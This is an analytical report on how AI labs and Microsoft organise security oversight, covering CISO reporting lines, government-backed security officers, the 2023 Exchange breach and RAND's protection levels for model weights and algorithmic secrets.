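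However, the committee can act only on what it knows. OpenAI's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations of major releases, and OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. That is better than hearing from executives alone, but OpenAI did not promise private meetings or give the CISO a right to call one. A representative who works for the executives may not want to criticise them in front of the board.

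The right to delay a release is also poorly suited to preventing theft, because a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them, months before customers see the model. Delaying the release keeps the weights off some of the machines that would serve customers, but it doesn't make an insecure research cluster any safer. To address that, the board would have to learn about the cluster and then use its more general power to order a change of course.

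Under OpenAI's governance framework, the CISO has a less direct route to the board. The CISO can propose changes to the framework, as can the general counsel, the Safety Advisory Group and others. The legal department then runs the process and helps determine which changes are necessary, and the board committee sees the important ones. This gives the CISO a voice in policy, but it doesn't help in an emergency or in a dispute with the executives.

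Anthropic announced plans for an executive risk council in October 2024, and NBC DFW, an American broadcaster, reported the following spring that the company had confirmed setting it up. The council's powers aren't clear from its name. A council of executives could settle disputes quickly and prevent a product manager from accepting a serious risk alone. But if the executives who run the products sit on it, the security team would be appealing to the people it disagrees with. A council also can't replace a line to the board, because executives normally answer to the chief executive.

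### Who the CISO reports to

A CISO's boss influences her pay and budget, and is usually the first to hear about a dispute. If that boss is also responsible for launching products, the CISO may have to appeal to someone above him to stop a launch.

Anthropic appears to have this arrangement. In October 2025, it announced that Rahul Patil would become chief technology officer, in charge of engineering across product, computing power and security, among other things. Its CISO is Vitaly Gudanets, with Clinton as his deputy, according to The Stack. Gudanets therefore probably reports to Patil, directly or through someone else, although the announcement doesn't give the CISO's reporting line.

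Under this structure, Patil understands both sides of a dispute between product and security engineers and can settle it in an afternoon. He can also move engineers between the two groups without negotiating with another executive. But he has to weigh product goals against security himself, and the chief executive may never hear about the disputes that security loses.

OpenAI's security team used to report directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman. In March 2026 he told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on fundraising, supply chains and data centre construction, The Information reported. The security team may get more attention from an executive with more time. However, an appeal to Altman now has to go past that executive, and his stated reason suggests he thought other matters needed his attention more. OpenAI's governance framework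 gives the CISO a role but does not specify whom the CISO reports to.

American securities rules require listed companies to describe to investors how they oversee cybersecurity, so Anthropic will have to do this if its planned share sale goes ahead. Meta is already listed, and in its annual report for 2023 it named Guy Rosen as the CISO in charge of its cybersecurity programme and described regular reports from management to the board, including through two board committees (Meta, 2024). Meta (2026) later told shareholders that it had reorganised its board committees in 2025, so the reporting route may have changed. Regular reports keep a board informed, but they don't necessarily let a CISO speak to it privately.

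OpenAI has had a similar argument about its safety staff. When its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in the summer of 2026, the company put safety and research under one leader, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, its research chief, said that safety work would get an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, The Next Web reported. Both points apply to security, because a team that works closely with researchers hears about an insecure design while it is still easy to change, but is less able to refuse if the researchers want to go ahead anyway.

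### Can a team both serve researchers and refuse them?

OpenAI presents its security team partly as a service to the rest of the company. Its job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists "enabling researchers" among the team's tenets and describes the team as committed to supporting all the company's products and research. OpenAI asks applicants to balance preventative controls against the friction they cause for users.

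This is sensible for most of a security team's work. A researcher who wants to share a large file with a colleague needs a safe way to do it, and she may stop asking if she expects a refusal. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton warns that if a security team says no to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), employees will adopt them anyway, where the team can't see what the agents do. People also tend to bring problems earlier to a team that helps them.

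Problems arise when no safe way exists, or when the safe way takes two months. A service team naturally judges itself by whether its users are happy, and a refusal makes them unhappy. If researchers' opinions also affect a security engineer's bonus or promotion, she has a personal reason to find the risk acceptable. She may not notice that this is affecting her judgment, because each exception looks small and helpful on its own.

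A security team can both help researchers and block some of their actions if people know in advance which actions it can block. A hospital pharmacist, for example, spends most of her day supplying the drugs doctors ask for, but she can refuse to dispense a dose that would kill the patient. Doctors don't usually see this as poor service. A lab could likewise write a short list of actions that need a security engineer's consent, such as copying weights to a new site, and have the team help with everything else. It could also keep researchers from having any influence over that engineer's pay.

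Unlike a lab's security engineer, the pharmacist also holds a licence from a public authority, which can take it away if she dispenses a drug she should have refused. Her employer can pressure her, but it can't change the conditions of her licence.

### Authority backed by the government

American companies that do classified work have security officers with this kind of outside support. A company needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it can be trusted with classified information. A federal regulation, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, sets the conditions. For most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks whether they comply.

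The company must name a senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the site's operations and can't delegate accountability for its security. This official appoints a facility security officer, who directs everyday measures such as training staff and controlling who sees classified documents. The company also needs a senior official for its insider-threat programme, who may be the facility security officer. All of them need personal clearances, so the government can block an appointment by refusing a clearance.

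Suppose the security officer finds engineers working on classified designs on a computer the government hasn't approved. The project manager refuses to stop because a deadline is close. The officer goes to the senior management official, who could overrule her, since he appointed her and the company pays her salary. But the company must report compromises of classified information, and inspectors may find the computer anyway. The government can then stop the company from receiving most new classified material until it fixes the problem, or revoke its clearance, which ends its classified work and might put it out of business if it depends on defence contracts.

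The officer therefore has little formal power over her boss, but she can tell him truthfully that the decision isn't entirely his. In the example from the previous section, a control cost $200 million and saved the company $150 million in expected losses, so the company rejected it. If leaving the control out also carried a 10 percent chance of losing contracts worth $1 billion in profit, the benefit would rise to $250 million, and the company would adopt the control even if its chief executive didn't care about outsiders.

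An internal veto is easier to remove than a government agency's. The chief executive, perhaps with the board's agreement, can change the rule that created it, replace the CISO or exempt a particular launch. A government agency doesn't work for the chief executive and earns nothing from the launch. It can also impose the same conditions on every contractor, so a company that obeys them needn't worry as much about losing business to one that doesn't.

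Outside authority has its own weaknesses. Inspectors visit only occasionally and depend heavily on what the company tells them. The government may hesitate to punish a supplier it needs, and a lab with the best model in the world would be very hard to replace. The system also doesn't stop every theft, as the stolen F-35 plans show. Finally, the government could use its power over clearances to pressure a company for reasons unrelated to security.

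An AI lab couldn't get the same protection just by obtaining a clearance, because the rules protect the government's classified information, and a lab's commercial model isn't classified merely because the lab also has a classified contract. Congress, or a government customer writing a contract, would have to extend similar duties to the model's weights. Copying the whole system would also be difficult for a lab, because personal clearances are generally open only to American citizens and many AI researchers aren't citizens. A narrower version might make a named executive responsible for the security of the weights and give a security officer the right to report to the government, without requiring every researcher to have a clearance.

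## Does putting security first work in other companies?

Microsoft is probably the best-documented case of a big technology company trying to put security above its other goals. Bill Gates ordered it to do so in 2002. Satya Nadella, its current chief executive, gave much the same order in 2024, after Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials.

### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, the hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, made up of officials and industry experts, investigated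 major incidents for the US government, and Microsoft cooperated with it fully.

The hackers had a stolen signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that the email service can check it's genuine. Anyone with the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the email service's checks meant it also worked for business and government accounts. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could get into practically any Exchange Online account in the world.

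Microsoft could have stopped this at several points. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated the replacement of keys for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was getting old. Other large cloud companies had defences that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system to keep a record of the passes it issued, which makes a forged one easier to spot.

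Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys shows how a company can put security second without anyone arguing against it. An outage is easier to notice than an old key, so Microsoft fixed the outage problem and put off building the automated system that would have fixed both problems.

Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion. State Department staff found it with an alert they had written, which used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. By then it had considered 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the theft had happened.

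The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's culture had "deprioritized" security investment and careful risk management. It wanted Nadella and Microsoft's directors to publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority than security work until security had improved substantially, so that the two wouldn't compete for resources.

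The board's evidence about specific errors is stronger than its evidence about Microsoft's culture, which it inferred largely from those errors. Almost any missing control looks like neglect after a break-in. But hindsight is a weaker excuse here because other cloud companies, unlike Microsoft, had learned from earlier attacks on identity systems.

### A warning about a login flaw

In June 2024, the American newsroom ProPublica described a more direct conflict between security and sales in *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says*. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a product that lets employees use one login for many programs. A hacker who had already broken into an organisation's own servers could use it to forge passes to the organisation's cloud services and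 look like a legitimate user.

Harris said he spent years asking Microsoft to warn customers and offer a workaround that would have made logging in less convenient. He said managers refused partly because a warning might have lost Microsoft a large government contract and helped its competitors. Soon after he left in 2020, investigators discovered that the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation had used the weakness.

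Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Its president, Brad Smith, was testifying to Congress the day the article appeared. He had not read it yet, but said the flaw was a concern for the whole industry, according to Government Technology's *Congress Probes Microsoft on Exchange Breach, Cyber Failures*.

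Microsoft has a point, because the attack works only after an earlier break-in and the security company CyberArk had publicly described the technique in 2017. But a flaw that affects the whole industry can still deserve a warning, and Microsoft's reply did not address what Harris said about the managers' motives, for which the evidence is mostly his own account. If he is right, the specialist who understood the danger could only give advice, and the people who could act on it were also responsible for sales.

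### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced a programme of security improvements, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024, Nadella sent all staff a memo that Microsoft later published as *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024). He wrote that if security conflicted with another priority, the answer was clear: "Do security." CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* reported that he named new features and support for old systems as things that might have to wait. In his later written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

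An engineer who wants to delay a launch can quote this memo to her manager. But the manager can launch on time without disobeying the memo by arguing that the remaining risk is small, so security doesn't conflict with the launch date. The memo doesn't specify who decides whether he is right.

Microsoft also linked pay to security from July 2024. Smith told Congress that one-third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on their cybersecurity work, GeekWire reported. Some coverage described this as one-third of the whole cash bonus, which makes the incentive sound much larger than it is.

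According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, 70 percent of CEO Satya Nadella's cash bonus depended on financial results and 30 percent on operational performance. If the operational part is the "individual" element, security determined about 10 percent of the bonus. The financial part paid 117 percent of its target and the operational part about 152 percent, so he received roughly 127 percent of his total target. If he had scored zero on security and the same on everything else, he would still have received about 112 percent. He also had a target stock award of $50 million, which depended on the company's long-term performance.

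Nadella has voluntarily taken a larger cut. Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement reported that he had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and the directors reduced it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63 percent to $79.1 million, mainly because of stock awards. In 2026 his pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million, which Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributed to falling revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

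Annual bonuses are also a poor fit for security because a failure may take years to appear. Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 and discovered the consequences in 2023, after it had paid two years of bonuses. Government Technology reported that Seth Magaziner, a member of Congress, suggested letting Microsoft reclaim the security part of a bonus if problems came to light later.

Microsoft made security a "core priority" in ordinary employees' performance reviews in August 2024, GeekWire reported. Everyone had to describe what they had done to make the company more secure. Microsoft dropped that question in November 2025, according to a Verge article reposted as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, but employees must still set at least one goal related to security. The annual question may not have changed much anyway, since an employee can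 usually find something to write.

The engineering effort was much larger. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put it at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The head of security also still reports directly to the chief executive. In February 2026, Nadella gave the job to Hayete Gallot, who had worked at Google Cloud, and her predecessor, Charlie Bell, moved to a job on engineering quality.

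Still, Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas it had stopped during its 2002 security campaign. For this reason, Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that the new initiative was the largest security effort in history. One employee quoted by The Verge said that Microsoft had released an AI coding model from Elon Musk's xAI in 2025 after "a rushed security review". This is a single anonymous complaint, but it describes the kind of decision that Nadella's memo was supposed to prevent.

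### Did Microsoft become more secure?

Most of the numbers in *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's progress report for July 2026, describe either work its staff have done or how widely the company has applied a protection.

| Figure | Type of measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99% of full-time staff completed mandatory training | Activity | Whether they act differently |
| More than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software fixed | Activity | How many attackers could have used them |
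| 1.4 million unused apps removed | Activity | How dangerous the remaining apps are |
| 99.97% of user and device pairs protected by logins that resist phishing | Coverage | Which accounts make up the other 0.03% |
| 83% of software pipelines blocked from unapproved sources | Coverage | What the other 17% can download |

Coverage is better evidence than activity, because a protection that applies nearly everywhere leaves attackers fewer ways in. But attackers need only one, and a company that protects 99.97 percent of its accounts could still miss the one they use. In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account without two-step login, then read the email of senior executives.

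Microsoft's progress towards its own targets is mixed. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) lists 28 objectives for the initiative as of April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) rates three as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten have made less progress more than two and a half years after the initiative began.

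The Russian intrusion isn't a fair test of Nadella's memo because it happened before the memo, although it worried the Cyber Safety Review Board that another state had got in only months after the Chinese hackers. A harder test came in July 2025, when attackers including Chinese state groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete, and the security company Eye Security counted about 400 victims. This time the hackers attacked Microsoft's customers through its software, without breaking into Microsoft itself.

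Two months later, in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw much more like the one from 2023. He could have used a token from his own test account to act as an administrator in almost any organisation that used Microsoft's identity system, because an old service didn't properly check which organisation the token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had abused it. This was a far better response than in 2023, but an outsider had again found the problem.

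Microsoft has also repaired the weakness behind the 2023 intrusion. It reported in September 2024 that it now stored its signing keys in dedicated hardware and replaced them automatically. Joyce (2024), a member of the board that had criticised Microsoft, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its foundations.

Microsoft has clearly done a lot of useful security work, but there is little evidence about whether its breaches have become rarer or smaller. Counting incidents wouldn't settle this, because attackers have improved too, and a company that gets better at detecting intrusions will find more of them. It would be more informative to know who discovers each intrusion, how long the attackers had been inside, and how much they could reach with one stolen credential. In the 2023 breach, a customer discovered the intrusion, the attackers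 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and one stolen credential could have given them access to almost every mailbox Microsoft hosted. The board can't return to check whether Microsoft has improved on these measures, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Does it matter whom the CISO reports to?

It's impossible to tell from a single company how much a CISO's position matters, because so much else changes at the same time, but comparisons across companies give some support for having the CISO report directly to the chief executive. In its 2014 survey of more than 9,000 executives, the consultancy PwC found that companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer, who runs a company's computer systems, lost 14 percent more working time to security incidents and 46 percent more money than companies whose CISO reported to the chief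 executive.

These large differences don't show that moving a CISO would cut losses by that much. A chief executive who cares about security is more likely both to want the CISO nearby and to pay for good defences, and the defences may account for most of the difference. The loss figures are also executives' estimates for their own companies, and many companies measure losses badly.

*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found fewer breaches at companies where an IT executive belonged to the top management team. This fits the PwC result, but an IT executive isn't a CISO and may care more about keeping systems running.

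*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and colleagues, 2016) examined breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Surprisingly, companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. The difference came mainly from new committees, and the likelihood of a reported breach fell as committees became more established.

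A new committee is unlikely to attract hackers, but a company may set one up because it has just had a breach or expects one. This reverse causation can easily make a useless or even helpful measure look harmful. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies have a breach, and none of the 1,000 has a security expert on its board. Half of the 100 then appoint one, as do 5 percent of the other 900. Of the 95 companies that now have an expert, 53 percent have had a breach, compared with under 6 percent of the rest. The experts appear to make a breach almost ten times as likely, even though every breach happened before they were appointed.

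Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting only breaches that happen after an appointment. But a company that appoints an expert because it is an attractive target will still have more breaches than others, and a good expert may also find and report intrusions that the company would have missed before. So the studies don't reliably show how much a reporting line or a board expert reduces risk. The case for these arrangements rests more on the reasons given earlier, such as the need for a CISO to be able to disagree safely with her boss.

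### The compliance budget

Even a CISO with the chief executive's full support depends on thousands of employees following the rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The employees weighed the trouble a rule caused them against the benefits they saw for themselves and their employer. Most people will accept some inconvenience for their employer's sake, but only a limited amount. The researchers called this amount the compliance budget, and argued that managers should manage it as carefully as a financial budget.

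Suppose a researcher will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a day, and four rules already take five minutes each. The company then adds a fifth that takes ten. She may follow the new rule, because managers are checking it, and make up the time by ignoring two old ones. If one of those kept her from copying sensitive files to her own laptop, adding a sensible rule has made the company less secure.

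Companies can increase the effort employees are willing to put into following security rules. Training can help employees see why a rule matters, and people comply more readily when their colleagues do. Monitoring and punishment can also raise compliance, though the company has to pay for the monitoring. The cheapest method is often to make the secure way of working quicker, as Microsoft did when it automated the replacement of signing keys.

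Seventeen interviews are enough to identify a mechanism, but not to measure how many people work around rules or how much effort they will accept. Employees may also give interviewers a more respectable reason than the real one. Still, the theory is a good reason for a security team to remove rules that achieve little before adding new ones.

### From Microsoft to an AI lab

Microsoft's most relevant lesson for AI labs is how easily a priority fades. Gates told staff in 2002 to choose security over new features, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2024 that the company had drifted away from this. Such an order can lose its force without being cancelled, as new managers arrive, competitors release something impressive, and each exception seems reasonable. A lab that relies on a memo from its chief executive can expect the same, probably sooner, because its staff and products change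 faster.

Microsoft also shows that a company can invest heavily in security and keep growing. In the year to June 2025, its revenue rose 15 percent to $281.7 billion and its operating income rose 17 percent. This is encouraging for labs, but Microsoft has established products and customers who would find it hard to leave. A lab whose model falls three months behind may lose business much faster. Microsoft's growth also suggests that customers did little to punish it for the 2023 intrusion, so a lab can't assume that better security will be profitable.

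No independent AI lab could copy the scale of Microsoft's effort, because none has anything close to 34,000 engineers to assign. But a lab also has less to repair. Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago and had to keep it working for a huge number of customers while replacing parts of it. A young lab can more easily redesign a system or move its weights to a few well-guarded machines, but only until hundreds of tools depend on the insecure version.

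The consequences of failure are worse for a lab. Once Microsoft understood the 2023 attack, it cancelled the stolen key, and the hackers immediately had to look for another way in, though they kept the emails they had taken. A lab can't cancel stolen weights. It also can't rely on a customer to notice the theft, as Microsoft did, because customers don't see who copies files inside the lab. Microsoft's approach of fixing weaknesses over several years is therefore riskier for a lab, which might lose its most valuable model in the first year.

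Research culture also makes the compliance budget more important. Microsoft's engineers could do most of their work without access to signing keys, so protecting the keys disrupted their work little. But rules that protect training methods get in the way of AI researchers' daily work, and the best researchers can move to a rival if they find the rules unbearable.

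## How do labs prevent leaks, and what does that cost their research?

Most leak controls protect either a lab's weights or its know-how, and the ones on weights disturb researchers far less.

### Controls on the weights

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to sensitive files. In October 2024, Anthropic added a list of planned security measures to the public change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework (Anthropic, 2023). Under the plan, nobody has permanent, powerful access to the model weights. An engineer who needs them gives a reason, gets an employee's approval, confirms the request with a hardware key and receives temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Researchers otherwise use tools that don't give them direct access to the weights. Anthropic called the plan non-binding but said many measures were already in place.

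These rules make it much harder for an employee to steal the weights, and they limit what a hacker can do with an employee's stolen password. They mainly slow the engineers who run the machines that hold the model, especially when something breaks at night. Researchers who study what happens inside a model may also lose time if the approved tools don't show them what they need.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation among the company's defences, which means a lone insider has to recruit or fool a colleague. The delay is easy to bear for rare actions, so this defence suits weights much better than know-how. If an approval takes ten minutes, a lab that copies its weights to new machines 20 times in a month loses a little over three hours that month. A researcher who needed the same approval for each of the 40 documents she opened in a day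 would lose more than six hours that day.

A thief who gets past the approvals still has to move the files out. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, copying them takes more than two days, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief could copy the weights more slowly, so the team also has to track how much data leaves in total over weeks.

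In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary and hoped to tighten them until a theft would be very difficult to complete before someone noticed. Setting the limits had also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The limits delay anyone who needs a new outside tool or has a large file to send, because they must wait for permission. They would do little to stop someone from leaking a training method, since a 20-kilobyte description of one would pass through the same connection in two thousandths of a second.

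### Why know-how is harder to guard

RAND extended its work on weights to algorithmic secrets in 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors. They took 38 of these from RAND's study of weights and added six:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
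- getting them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- planting training data that later makes a model leak secrets

Most of the additions involve seeing or hearing something, which can be enough to steal an idea but is an impractical way to steal terabytes of weights. A photograph of a whiteboard may show the whole method, and in 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a vibrating crisp packet.

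A lab can rule out many attacks by keeping its model weights on servers and off laptops, as RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) benchmark for weights requires. It can't confine a training method in the same way, because its researchers know the method.

A lab's most valuable secrets can be simple ideas rather than large files. According to participants in RAND's workshop, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to leak through a conversation at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power, provided it had the data and engineers to use them.

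Some secrets don't stay secret for long. Customers can see a new feature as soon as the lab releases it, and competitors may then work out how to build it. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product and could remain valuable for years, so it makes sense for a lab to spend more effort guarding the trick than the feature.

### What RAND recommends at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, aimed at the same five classes of attackers as SL1 to SL5. As with SL1 to SL5, each level includes the protections of the levels below it. Each also includes the corresponding protections for weights.

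| Level | Examples of what it adds for algorithmic secrets | Burden on the lab, in RAND's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | Access by job role; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal secrecy labels; named compartments; no personal devices or USB sticks; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
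| 4 | Isolated networks; encryption between compartments; travel rules; a duty to report relationships | Likely to reshape how the lab works |
| 5 | Government-style vetting; no remote work; on-site living quarters | Severe |

RAND leaves the choice of level to each lab. A lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. RAND thinks many labs may already meet the first two levels, and compares level 3 to what defence contractors and other regulated companies do. Levels 4 and 5 would probably require help from national security agencies, and some of the preparations, such as secure buildings, could take years.

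The main difference between the levels is compartmentalisation, which means giving staff only the information their work requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the lab writes down who belongs to each compartment and gives some compartments codewords. At level 4 even a privileged user in one compartment can't open another compartment's files, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

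If a lab has ten secret projects and every researcher can see all of them, one spy can take everything. If each researcher can see only one, the spy gets a tenth of it. But this also prevents the teams in all 45 possible pairs of projects from comparing notes. Most of those conversations would have produced nothing useful, but the lab can't know in advance which ones would have helped. RAND calls the level 5 rule particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

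Some of RAND's measures have also become harder to adopt since its workshop in May 2025. Level 4 forbids AI coding assistants that don't run locally. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, so to comply, the company would presumably have to run a copy of Claude inside each isolated network and protect that copy's weights too.

### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI calls its compartments "tents". In 2024, while it was developing its o1 model (codenamed Strawberry), employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access to it, even in shared parts of the office, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. By July 2025 OpenAI had extended the practice and added isolated computer systems, stricter vetting of staff and fingerprint scans for sensitive areas.

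OpenAI's tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The person added that OpenAI was gradually giving more people access to the things they needed, but not to others.

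An "everything or nothing" tent is bad for both security and research. Someone who needs a single result either gets access to the whole project and learns more than she should, or gets nothing and can't do her job. The later improvement suggests that some of the harm to research came from boundaries that were too coarse. But finer boundaries take more work, because somebody has to decide who needs each piece of information and keep those decisions up to date.

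OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, but sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said the overhaul was not a response to any single incident. If DeepSeek was the main worry, secrecy between OpenAI's own teams was an odd remedy. It would not have prevented the distillation OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, which needs only the answers a model gives to customers.

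Anthropic's 2024 plan instead divides information by clearance level, job role, and type of asset, and it covers training techniques and the settings used in training. With access based on roles, two people who train models can probably still discuss their work across projects, while someone who works on billing sees none of it. This should interfere less with research than tents do, but a spy who gets a job on the training team would learn more.

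### Watching and training staff

Compartments limit what a spy can take but don't identify her, so an insider-threat team looks for warning signs, such as an engineer downloading far more than usual or opening files unrelated to her work. The monitoring takes little of most researchers' time, though some will resent it, and an innocent person may have to explain unusual activity to an investigator.

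In June 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team. The company confirmed this to The Information and said it had to adapt the team to the wider range of threats it faced as it grew, according to Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI may have wanted people with different skills or a smaller team, but it's hard to tell which without knowing how many people left and whether they were replaced. A spokesperson said in October 2026 that OpenAI's security team included people with experience of insider risk, so the company did not abolish the function. Even a sensible reorganisation may have weakened the team for a while, though, because new investigators need time to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

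Anthropic's plan also includes regular sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance devices, as NBC Los Angeles reported in spring 2025. A sweep barely disrupts research, but it finds only devices that are there at the time. The precaution has looked less excessive since October 2026, when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

OpenAI also trains its staff to recognise spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. It warns them about seduction too.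 Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

Warning staff about spies hardly slows research, and it addresses what worried RAND's experts most. They ranked human contact, which includes staff giving secrets away by accident in conversation or at conferences, above every other kind of threat. But a researcher who knows to be wary of seductive strangers may still tell a friend at another lab why an experiment failed, without realising that it's a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect. A short, specific list of those details might therefore prevent more leaks than another story about seduction, such as the one OpenAI tells its staff about champagne in a Russian hotel room.

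Overly broad rules can also silence people with good reasons to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three dispute OpenAI's account. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2, alongside basic measures such as encrypting laptops.

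### The case for openness

AI labs grew out of academic research, where scientists discuss their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published by NDTV.

Openness within a lab helps its research. A researcher who can read other teams' code may discover that someone tried her idea last year and it failed, which saves her a month. She may also spot a mistake that affects five projects. A need-to-know rule requires somebody to judge beforehand who will need a piece of information, which is often impossible in research. Openness also helps with hiring, because a good researcher with several offers may prefer a lab that lets her see its most interesting work.

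The best-known example of this approach is OpenAI's shared code repository, or "monorepo", where staff could see projects unrelated to their own work. Reuters' five sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a website for storing code, and Slack, a chat service. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that everything at the company ran on Slack and that he had received about ten emails in his time there. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* reported that the staff grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 during his first year. Sharing information this widely was fairly safe among a few hundred colleagues, but it became much riskier as thousands more people joined.

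OpenAI said it keeps its weights, critical details of its models, and much of its most sensitive work out of the monorepo. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. But a repository without the most valuable secrets can still give a spy a good idea of what each team is doing and whom to approach next.

Wide internal access also helps outsiders who take over an employee's account. The security company Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers did this in July 2026, with help from an Anthropic model, and reached OpenAI's monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and took steps to make similar attacks harder.

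The monorepo's size and complexity used to offer some protection, because a spy might have needed months to find anything useful. An AI agent can now search it quickly. The engineer arrested in October had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing.

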